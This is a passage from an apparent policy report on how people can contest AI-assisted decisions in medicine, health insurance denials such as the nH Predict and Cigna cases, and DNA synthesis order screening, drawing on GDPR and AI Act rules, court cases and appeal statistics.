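| Use of data | What types of data did the AI use? Where did they come from? | A photograph and his age; the clinic's camera and his medical record |
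| Bias | What data did developers train it on? Who labelled them? How did anyone test for bias? | Photographs of mostly pale skin; two dermatologists; by age and sex, but not skin colour |
| Performance | How accurate is it? How do they know? What were the key indicators? What are the alternatives? What would reopen the diagnosis? | It finds 90% of melanomas; a test on 2,000 photographs; an even border; a 6% chance of melanoma; growth or bleeding |
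| Division of labour | What did the AI do? What did the staff do? Who is legally responsible? | It classified the photograph; a dermatologist approved the result without seeing him; the clinic |

Ploug and Holm expect most patients to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation, so the clinic would have to tell every patient only that the doctor used AI advice. The clinic and the developer would need to have the rest of this information ready, and the clinic would have to train its staff to explain it. If the answers suggest a relevant bias, the patient could ask for an investigation of their own case. One way to investigate is to change an input, run the software again and see whether the result changes.

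Ploug and Holm argue that meeting these requirements costs money but does not make a system less accurate. They contrast the requirements with "simulatability", a much stricter standard under which a person must be able to work through every calculation behind an output. That standard would rule out many of the best models. The argument is convincing for most of the 13 items, which concern how people built, tested and used the system, but less so for the key indicators, because explanations of a model's output can be unreliable.

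In a dispute, the details of the case will probably be more useful than general statistics. The man can't tell from an accuracy of 90% whether his own diagnosis is wrong, but if the AI relied on an even border, he can point to a ragged edge that the photograph missed. Ploug and Holm say much less about what happens next, including who re-examines the mole, how soon, and what the man receives if he was right.

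### Patients as co-reasoners

Patients could also question an AI's output before the doctor acts on it. Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, want doctors to treat patients as co-reasoners who help interpret the output. They borrow from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who draws on Kant to describe reasoning as something people do together as "fellow workers", listening to each other and offering reasons that others could accept.

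Patients can contribute more than their treatment preferences, because they also know facts that should count as evidence. For example, a patient may go without pain relief if a doctor trusts an opioid risk score over the patient's own account. Patients don't need medical expertise to challenge a decision, because a simple question such as "Why do you think the computer is right?" can make a doctor reconsider.

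Salloch and Eriksen hope that such questions will reduce automation bias. They cite research in which people reasoned more carefully when they knew they would have to justify themselves but didn't know what kinds of reasons they would need. But they also report that making users of decision aids more accountable has done little to reduce automation bias. They reply that a conversation puts a different kind of pressure on the doctor, especially if the screen shows the underlying data next to the recommendation. This is plausible, but they offer no trial to support it.

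They answer three objections to co-reasoning. The first is that it is too demanding for busy doctors and sick patients. They respond that parts of it already happen and that doctors can adapt it to the circumstances. The second is that the idea is vague about institutions. They admit this but say it is deliberate, because a screening appointment and a treatment decision call for different arrangements. The third is that it shifts blame to patients. They deny this, arguing that a patient who gives reasons takes part in the discussion but does not become liable for the outcome.

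In *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, Holm and Ploug (2024) argue that patients should have the option to contest a diagnosis but no duty to reason about it. They compare the doctor to a car mechanic who reads an electronic diagnostic system. The mechanic should explain the fault when asked and respond properly to a polite challenge, but the customer may also just drop off the car in the morning and collect it in the evening. They support co-reasoning for patients who want it, but point out that the arguments for it apply equally well when no AI is involved.

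They also object to Salloch and Eriksen's claim that an explanation succeeds if it establishes trust. By that standard, a doctor who knew a system's strengths and weaknesses should mention only the strengths. This objection seems right, and it matters for redress because a patient who hears only reassuring facts has no grounds for challenging the decision.

Co-reasoning also requires a conversation. Holm and Ploug note that doctors often rely on scan or pathology reports and can't easily question whoever produced them. A woman whose mammogram comes back clear may never speak to a radiologist. Co-reasoning therefore suits a consultation about treatment far better than mass screening.

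### When the GDPR treats a decision as automated

If the home care patient lives in the EU, her rights depend on what the official did. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If such a decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

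Losing eight hours of care a week is clearly significant, so the argument would be about the word "solely". Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, token human involvement is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in the case of drivers whom Uber had cut off for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had made the decisions, but the court found too little evidence that their involvement was more than symbolic.

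The EU's Court of Justice examined an earlier step in the decision process in SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, SCHUFA refused to tell her how it had weighted her data. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

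The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score. Chiodo and colleagues cite this lending case, though strictly the Court treated the agency's score, not the lender's refusal, as the automated decision.

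A decision can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. If an outside company scores home care patients and officials follow the score almost automatically, the woman could argue that the score decided her case. This argument is less certain if the authority runs the software itself, because SCHUFA concerned two separate organisations, but the Court's concern about gaps in protection would still support her.

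Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, deals with the explanation people can demand of an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles the assessor had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not.

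From an explanation of this kind, the home care patient might learn that the software would have recommended 19 hours if her records had said she could not climb stairs. She would then know what to dispute. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against hers. The company can't simply refuse to explain, as the developer did in Houston.

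Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations count automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could make the same decision. People would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. The change would mainly affect businesses such as lenders and insurers. It was not part of the July 2026 amendment, which changed the AI Act and rules on aviation and machinery but not the GDPR. Agent Liability EU, a website about AI law, had suggested that the GDPR changes could proceed more slowly. Article 22 keeps its present wording unless the European Parliament and the member states agree to change it.

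### What the AI Act adds

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone who has grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office can also act on complaints about the systems it supervises. These complaints can start an investigation, but they don't oblige the authority to restore anyone's care. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states had yet to appoint their authorities in the summer of 2026, so some people may have no national authority to complain to.

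Article 86 is closer to what an individual needs. Under the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers decisions with a human in the loop, which Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* identifies as an important advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR.

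However, Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. The list includes decisions by public authorities about access to healthcare and essential benefits, so the home care patient should qualify. It also includes emergency triage and the pricing of health insurance. But software that reads mammograms is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, which the Act handles separately from Annex III. A woman whose cancer the software missed would therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86. If a radiologist genuinely read her scan, she would have none under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions either, and would have to rely on ordinary medical complaints and negligence law.

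AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, also expects the new right to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the older right in the GDPR.

Article 86 is in force on paper, but it is not clear that anyone can use it yet. A consumer manual from the Sozialministerium, written before the amendment, gives the article's starting date as August 2, 2026. The amendment did not change that date, because it postponed only parts of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page, which shows the amended text, places the article in Chapter IX.

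But the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, and for Annex III uses they start on December 2, 2027. The exemption for older systems has much the same effect, because it applies to Article 86 as well as to the human oversight duties. Every system in use today predates the deadline, so it is hard to see which decisions Article 86 could cover now. Since older systems in public authorities need not comply until August 2030, the home care patient could wait years for her explanation.

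In the meantime, she may not know to ask for one. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or assist a decision about them, but that duty has also been postponed.

### How a weak review can cost people their rights

Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a human took part in the decision, so an organisation can try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer. A token reviewer should not count, so Clyde (2021) overstates the loophole in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* by arguing that companies "merely need to institute human review departments" to avoid the GDPR's protections. But a person who wants to use Article 22 has to find out what the reviewer actually did.

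| What the official does | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86, once usable |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no part | Applies | Applies where no other EU law already gives the right |
| Approves without considering the case | Should apply, but is hard to prove | Applies |
| Genuinely reconsiders the case | Does not normally apply | Applies |

The home care patient is worst off if the official approved the cut without really checking the software's recommendation, because the authority can still say that a human made the decision. If she can't disprove this, she may lose the right to contest the decision under Article 22, along with the explanation that the Court described in Dun and Bradstreet Austria. She can still ask for a copy of her data and have the note about the stairs corrected, but the GDPR would not then require anyone to reconsider her hours.

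It is difficult for someone outside the authority to prove that an official deferred to the AI, and a high approval rate is not enough. Better evidence would include how long the official had the patient's records open, what else the official looked at, and how often the official rejects recommendations that turn out to be wrong, but the authority holds all of this evidence. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply, which helps once a case reaches a regulator or a court, though few patients will get that far.

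The rule can also discourage organisations from testing their own safeguard. If a health authority plants errors among an official's cases and finds that the official misses most of them, it has produced evidence that its decisions may legally count as automated. An authority that never runs such a test has no such evidence to disclose. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, warn that overseers without adequate training, competence or authority could be worse than none because they create a false sense of legitimacy. In the home care case, that false legitimacy would also have legal consequences.

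Lawmakers could remove this incentive by basing the right to contest on how seriously a decision affects someone, whether or not a human approved it. Article 86 already does this for the right to an explanation, within its narrow scope, but it does not entitle people to a new decision.

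## Health insurance denials: review and appeal in practice

In the United States, patients can appeal an insurer's refusal to pay whether a doctor or a computer made the decision, so an insurer can't remove that right by adding a token human reviewer. Many insurers also have to report how often they refuse to pay and how many appeals succeed, which makes it possible to estimate how many decisions the appeals process corrects.

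Many of these figures concern prior authorization, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. The most detailed figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have a disability.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an 80-year-old woman with a Medicare Advantage plan has had surgery for a broken hip. Her doctor wants to move her from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. The hospital sends the insurer a request with her records. AI may have drafted some of this material. Hospitals use AI to write up visits and prepare requests, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) by KFF, an American health research organisation.

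The insurer's software compares the request with the plan's criteria. Older systems follow a fixed decision tree, while newer ones learn from past claims and predict the decision. KFF cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states in which 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks such as prior authorization. If the request clearly qualifies, the software may approve it without anyone reading it. Otherwise a reviewer looks at it. Medicare Advantage rules require a health care professional to review any denial on medical grounds.

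The median response took about one day in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), although insurers had 14 days for standard requests. If the insurer denies the request, it sends the woman a letter with the reason and instructions for an appeal. If she appeals, the insurer reconsiders its own decision, and her doctor can add evidence, such as a note that she lives alone up two flights of stairs. She waits for the result in a hospital bed, or at home without the care. Appeals about nursing facilities took six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more, according to federal data in LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*.

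If the insurer still refuses, a Medicare Advantage case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. People with private insurance, whether from an employer or from the Marketplaces where individuals buy their own plans, have to request this external review themselves. The insurer must accept the result, but federal rules limit external review to disputes about medical necessity. *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a June 2026 report from the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, cites a study in which these disputes made up just 5% of denials. Someone denied over missing paperwork or an excluded service may never reach an outside reviewer.

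Even if the insurer approves the woman's stay, it can later send a notice that coverage will end on a certain date. The best-known lawsuit about AI in health insurance is largely about decisions to end coverage.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, manages care after a hospital stay for its parent company and for other insurers. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier patients and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. An estimate like this can help a family plan for the patient's return home. The dispute is about whether UnitedHealth treated it as a limit.

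Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the nH Predict tool to deny care in place of doctors' judgement. They also alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and presented this figure as the tool's error rate. UnitedHealth says that only medical directors make coverage decisions, according to *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* (Snowbeck, 2026) in the *Minnesota Star Tribune*.

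The judge dismissed several claims but let the families sue for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. This meant patients could try to enforce the company's promise of human review. According to DistilINFO, a health technology news site, the judge also excused the families from completing every stage of appeal before suing, because he considered the process effectively futile.

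U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated March 9, sets out which documents UnitedHealth must give the plaintiffs. They include:

- policies and staff training for nursing facility claims since 2017;
- records of how nH Predict works, what the company wanted from it, and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions;
- projected savings on post-hospital care from buying naviHealth;
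- performance evaluations, pay and discipline records for the staff who recommend how much care to cover, including medical directors;
- the work of the company's internal AI review board on nH Predict.

The court did not make UnitedHealth hand over the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind nH Predict. This may matter less than it seems, because the code could show how the tool arrives at 17 days but not whether a medical director felt free to approve 25, which the pay and discipline records might show. The court left open the central question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

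Later filings have mostly concerned procedure. On August 10 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can block lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs replied a week later, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), that the request came too late. One of their theories is that members overpaid for insurance because they did not get the claims review they had paid for. At that point the plaintiffs had not yet filed their motion to represent all affected members.

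The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) has gone further than the court, though not as far as the plaintiffs. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley cited the subcommittee's earlier finding that the insurer's denial rate for nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent bought naviHealth. The timing is suspicious, but a new owner can change criteria and staff as well as software. Insurers told the subcommittee that people made every final denial. The subcommittee documented ways in which employees "may have been pressured" to follow automated recommendations, but did not establish that they were.

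The most reliable figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a review by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). It covers 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024 on requests to enter a nursing facility. The contractor naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, while insurers denied 11% of those they handled themselves and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. For UnitedHealthcare, the figure was 99.7%, according to the senators.

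These numbers show that something was badly wrong with the first review. They are much weaker evidence about nH Predict, because they cover admissions rather than the end of a stay and do not record which software the reviewers used. The 19 insurers together reversed 95% of the denials that patients appealed, so weak first reviews can't be a problem only at naviHealth.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

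The dispute over Cigna is about bills for care that patients have already received. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software flagged claims where the procedure did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors reportedly signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A later lawsuit makes similar allegations.

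Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures, which helps doctors get paid faster, and that it can't deny anyone care because the patient has already had the treatment. That last point is true, but patients may still have to pay for the treatment if the claim is denied. In the Commonwealth Fund's survey, which covers all private insurers, nearly 70% of people with a denied claim said the denial cost their household more money, and 43% said they were still paying off the resulting debt.

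A system that matches codes against a list is hardly advanced AI, so better technology would not necessarily have fixed the problem. The doctors had the authority to reverse any denial, but if the reported average is right, they didn't have, or didn't take, the time to find out which ones they should reverse.

KFF reported in May 2026 that class actions over insurers' algorithms were still pending. In a related case, the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without considering whether each patient needed the care. The company settled by setting up a fund to compensate patients. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI.

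### How many denials appeals correct

Medicare Advantage insurers handled nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. Insurers therefore reversed about 9.3% of all denials at least in part (11.5% × 0.807).

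The figures are far lower for claims filed after treatment. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers selling plans through the federal Marketplace website denied about 85 million in-network claims. Patients appealed about 263,000 of these denials, and insurers upheld 66% of those appealed.

| Per 100 denials | Appealed | Reversed | Never appealed |
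|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5 | 9.3 | 88.5 |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facility admission, June 2024 | 18 | 17.1 | 82 |
| Marketplace claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 99.7 |

Very few Marketplace plan denials reach an outside reviewer. KFF counted at least 5,881 external appeals, or about one for every 14,000 denials. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of Marketplace members knew they had a right to an external appeal.

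In a Commonwealth Fund survey of 4,589 working-age adults with private insurance, conducted between July and October 2025, 21% said their insurer had denied care that a doctor recommended for them or a family member in the past year. About half of them appealed. Among those who challenged a prior authorization denial, 30% got the recommended care approved, 25% got approval for something different, and a third were denied again. If half of the people with prior authorization denials appealed, about 15 in every 100 got the recommended care approved on appeal.

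The survey and the insurers' records can both be right because they count different things. People remember the denials that mattered to them, and may describe a long argument on the phone as an appeal. Insurers' records include every small denied bill, many of which a patient might never notice. The survey also covers younger people with private insurance, not Medicare. The survey is probably more informative about what happens after a denial that upsets someone, while the records better show the share of all denials that anyone formally reconsiders.

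People who didn't appeal often believed it would make no difference, doubted they had the right, or didn't know whom to contact. The belief that an appeal would make no difference is usually wrong in Medicare Advantage but quite reasonable in a Marketplace plan.

KFF found that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of the standard prior authorization denials that patients appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people with low incomes) and 43% in the Marketplace. These figures leave out the number of appeals. KFF also used a smaller group of insurers than in the earlier figures and weighted them by membership, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage doesn't show that appeals became less successful.

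### Why the overturn rate says little about everyone else

Patients who appeal denials are not a random sample. They are more likely to have a strong case, an expensive treatment at stake and a doctor willing to help. If insurers reverse 81% of the denials that patients appeal, it does not follow that 81% of all denials are wrong. The nH Predict complaint relies on much the same inference.

If every appeal in 2024 reached the right result, each row below would produce the Medicare Advantage figures of 11.5 appeals per 100 denials and an 80.7% overturn rate.

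| Wrong denials per 100 | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Rightly denied patients who appeal | Errors among denials never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62% | 3% | 6% |
| 40 | 23% | 4% | 35% |
| 81 | 11.5% | 11.5% | 81% |

The last row is hard to believe because it is the only one where patients with hopeless cases are as likely to appeal as patients with good ones. We can't tell from the overturn rate alone which of the other rows is closer to the truth.

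Measuring how often insurers wrongly deny care requires reviewing denials that nobody appealed. A 2022 inspector general report came close to this by examining a random sample of prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019. It found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed. The 13% error rate is much lower, but it still affects many people when insurers deny 4.1 million requests a year.

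Part of the gap may come from missing documents. If the hospital forgot to send the therapist's assessment and includes it with the appeal, the insurer can be right to reverse a denial that was reasonable given the original file. The patient waits just as long in these cases, but the way to prevent them is to improve the request form rather than the review.

A high overturn rate can also mean that the appeal process works well. The inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers may review first appeals carefully because an independent reviewer automatically sees any denial they uphold. A low rate could reflect careful first decisions or appeal reviewers who repeat the first reviewer's mistakes. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation, and the American Hospital Association (AHA) notes that rates ranged from 14% to 86% across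 insurers. Determining which explanation fits the insurer at 14% would require an independent review of the files.

### What the rules require

American rules mostly specify who must make a denial and what that person must consider. They are much weaker on whether anyone checks.

| Rules | Who must review | What they must consider | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A health care professional, for denials on medical grounds | The patient's circumstances and Medicare's own coverage criteria | An independent reviewer, if the insurer upholds the denial on appeal |
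| California's SB 1120 | A physician or other qualified professional | The patient's medical history and circumstances | State agencies, which may inspect the software |
| WISeR pilot | A licensed clinician, before any refusal | Medicare's coverage criteria | The Medicare agency, which supervises the contractors |
| Self-funded employer plans | No federal rule specific to AI | A "full and fair" review | The Department of Labor |

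Since 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly. An insurer may not decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's circumstances. The Medicare agency's 2024 guidance covers tools like nH Predict. An insurer may use a predicted length of stay to help it make a decision, but may not end a patient's care based on the prediction alone.

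The automatic independent review is a real check, but on the 2024 figures it would reach only about 2 in 100 denials, because the rest are either never appealed or reversed by the insurer on appeal. For those, the agency relies on reported totals, which don't show the type of service. It is testing more detailed reporting this year. The inspector general also recommended that the agency address whatever is going wrong in first reviews of nursing facility requests, which the agency neither accepted nor rejected.

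California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies before, during and after treatment. The AI software that insurers use must treat patients fairly, and insurers must review its results periodically, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Four more states passed laws in 2025 to stop insurers from using AI to deny care. In Arizona, a health care provider must independently review a request before the insurer refuses it. Illinois requires review by a "clinical peer", and Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit the software at any time. Digital Health Insights reported that nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026. Others have followed, including Iowa, where HF 2635 allows AI to make the first review but not to be the "sole basis" for a denial, according to Becker's *7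 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*.

"Sole basis" is a weak test, because an insurer whose doctors sign denials in batches can say that a person made every decision, as the health authority did in the home care example. An audit of the software would not reveal the problem, because the software might be working as designed. A regulator would need the insurer's records of how its doctors handled each file.

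State laws also don't cover many of the people they seem to protect. Most workers with insurance through their job are in self-funded plans, where the employer pays the claims, and federal law generally exempts these plans from state insurance rules. The Department of Labor has not yet explained what a "full and fair" review means when an insurer uses AI. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome, which could remove some state protections.

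The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot brings AI-assisted prior authorization into traditional Medicare. It began on January 1, 2026, in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, and covers services such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. Technology companies process the requests, and the Medicare agency pays them a share of the money saved when Medicare doesn't pay for inappropriate care, adjusted for their performance. A clinician must approve each refusal, but that clinician works for a company that earns more when refusals rise. Critics see the same conflict of interest in private insurers.

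### The case for automation

Insurers have good reasons to check requests, and some evidence supports them. Their trade group, AHIP, pointed Snowbeck to an earlier inspector general estimate that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary. Prior authorization for non-emergency ambulance trips saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, according to KFF. Traditional Medicare has no shareholders, yet it denied 22.9% of the requests it reviewed in 2024, although it reviews only a short list of services it considers prone to overuse.

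Automation could make these checks less burdensome. Software can approve routine requests in seconds, leaving reviewers more time for difficult ones. It could also alert a hospital to a missing document before the insurer issues a denial. Administrative problems such as missing information and duplicate claims accounted for 25% of the reasons Marketplace insurers gave for denials in 2024.

This argument is strongest for approvals. If software wrongly approves a nursing stay, the insurer loses some money, but if it wrongly refuses one, the woman with the broken hip may fall at home. An insurer can therefore automate approvals with little risk to patients and leave refusals to human reviewers. But those reviewers then see only files the software declined to approve, and a busy reviewer may take that as a recommendation to refuse.

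The claim that AI makes fewer mistakes than people do is harder to assess. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a summary of Stanford University research, reports that many insurers do not document how accurate their models are or test them for bias. The researchers also worry that AI will make flawed reviews cheaper. An insurer that spends $50 on a review has no reason to check a $40 test, but might check every one if a review cost 50 cents.

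Some insurers are cutting back on prior authorization. UnitedHealthcare said in May 2026 that it was dropping the requirement for 30% of the services that had needed it. AHIP's other defence, in Axios' *ACA insurers deny 20% of claims* (2025), is that "an appeal is always available". That is close to true of internal appeals, but it offers little reassurance because fewer than 1% of Marketplace denials lead to one.

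### Appeals written with AI

Patients can now use AI too, with tools that take a denial letter, the plan's documents and the patient's records and draft an appeal citing the relevant coverage rules. Some services charge a fee and others, such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health, are free. By November 2026 the idea was familiar enough that *TIME* published a guide, *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026).

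AI tools that draft appeal letters address some of the reasons people give for not appealing. A patient can use them to find out whom to write to and to draft a letter in a few minutes instead of an afternoon. They may be especially useful when the first request lacked a document, since software is good at comparing a file with a checklist. A patient still has to check the letter, because a chatbot can invent a citation or misstate a diagnosis. The federal health privacy law covers insurers and hospitals but not most technology companies, so records a patient uploads may have less protection than they had at the hospital.

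The federal figures don't show whether a person or AI wrote an appeal, so AI's effect on the number of appeals is still guesswork. The increase could be large, though. Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 470,000 denials in 2024. If they had appealed half of all their denials, as people in the Commonwealth Fund survey did, insurers would have faced about 2 million appeals. In the Marketplace, an appeal rate of just 10% would mean 8.5 million appeals, more than 30 times the present number.

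Insurers could respond by hiring more reviewers or by denying fewer requests. Fewer denials would be best for patients, and this is possible because a denial that almost always leads to a successful appeal saves the insurer little. But insurers could also spend less time on each appeal, or have AI summarise the letters that patients wrote with AI and recommend an answer for a doctor to approve.

That would weaken the appeal just as more people began to use it, because a doctor who reads only a summary may never see the sentence about the two flights of stairs. The overturn rate would be a poor warning sign because it would probably fall anyway as people with weaker cases began to appeal. An insurer could then cite the fall as proof that its first decisions had improved.

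## Biotechnology: screening DNA orders and reading genetic variants

In biotechnology, people who need redress often don't know that anything has gone wrong, unlike a patient whose insurer has refused to pay. If a company ships dangerous DNA to the wrong customer, the people endangered never hear about the order. If a laboratory misreads a gene, the patient gets the result but can't tell that it is wrong, and the evidence that would reveal the mistake may not exist for years.

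### How a company checks an order

A laboratory that wants a piece of DNA sends a supplier the sequence of letters, called nucleotides, and the supplier makes it. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual checks. The supplier verifies customers' identities when they open an account, and checks the payment method and delivery details with each order. Software then compares the sequence with databases of known organisms, usually to find the one it most resembles. If the sequence matches a dangerous pathogen or toxin, it is called a "sequence of concern" and the order goes to a specialist.

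Many customers have a good reason to order such a sequence. Vaccine developers, for example, need genes from the viruses they are working on. Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group whose members account for most of the market, members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to laboratories "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research", according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019).

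There is no agreed test for whether a customer ordering DNA is legitimate. Rose and colleagues ask whether a scientist needs relevant publications, and whether a company registration is enough for a start-up that makes diagnostic tests. Two specialists could follow the same guidance and reach opposite decisions about the same customer.

AI-designed sequences have also put screening under strain, a problem that NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* discusses. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.)

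### False alarms, time and money

The best published figures on false alarms come from the developers of SecureDNA, a free automated screening system. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) ran it on more than 150,000 sequences that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. Without proof of authorisation, the system would have refused 0.27% of them. Thirty sequences, or 0.019% of the total, were false alarms caused by DNA from a harmless or unregulated relative of a controlled virus.

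About 93% of the refusals correctly matched the control list. When software is this precise, the specialist's main job is to judge the customer. The test can't show how well the system would stop an attacker, because it used orders that suppliers had been willing to fill.

Other estimates of the workload are much higher. Rose and colleagues estimate that about 5% of orders are flagged and that each flagged order takes several hours of work. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites a British cost study which estimated that checking the customer costs £73 for each flagged order, compared with 53p for checking the sequence. A supplier that skips these checks can charge less than one that does them.

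Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could make the customer check cheaper. They built 41 profiles from real researchers and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Five AI models and two of the paper's own co-authors then looked up:

- whether the customer worked at the institution they named;
- whether that institution did life sciences research;
- whether the email address belonged to it;
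- whether the customer or institution was on a sanctions list;
- what related work they had published or patented.

The best AI set-up was right on 90.2% of the first four checks, and the people were right on 89.0%. With so few profiles, the study could have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. The cost difference was clearer, at $1.18 per customer with AI and $14.04 without it. The people were co-authors who knew the field but were not trained screeners, so a supplier's own staff might do better.

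In the AI version, a person still decides whether to ship the order, refuse it or ask for more documents. Acelas and colleagues insist on this, but they didn't test how good those decisions were. Their timings imply that the person spent about 1.2 minutes on each AI report, whereas the whole job took 15.6 minutes by hand. If the AI's errors were independent, about a third of customers would have at least one wrong answer among the four checks (1 − 0.902⁴ = 34%). A specialist who reads a tidy report that quickly may not notice a wrong answer. In a small separate test with a fabricated customer, eight of the ten AI set-ups accepted a fictitious institution as real.

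### Who can object

A customer whose order is refused can send a grant letter or ask the university's biosafety officer to vouch for the project. SecureDNA makes the officer's approval part of the ordering process. The officer approves a list of organisms that a laboratory may work with, and the system then allows the laboratory's orders for their DNA.

The supplier may not explain much about why it refused an order. Rose and colleagues point out that details about a flagged sequence could help someone with bad intentions get around the screening. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, but it means an honest customer may not know what evidence would help. Customers such as students, new companies and researchers in poorer countries are likely to face longer checks because neither AI nor a person can find much public information about them.

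The share who appeal (a) is zero among people endangered by a wrongly filled order. The earlier formula for surviving errors then reduces to E × (1 − c), so these people's protection depends on how many bad orders the software and the specialist catch beforehand. An investigation after an outbreak might identify the supplier, but it can't reverse the harm.

Specialists also get almost no practice at catching malicious orders. If one flagged customer in 10,000 is malicious, a specialist who reviews ten flagged customers a day, 250 days a year, would see a malicious one about once every four years. Baum and colleagues cite a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of DNA from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus.

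### The rules in late 2026

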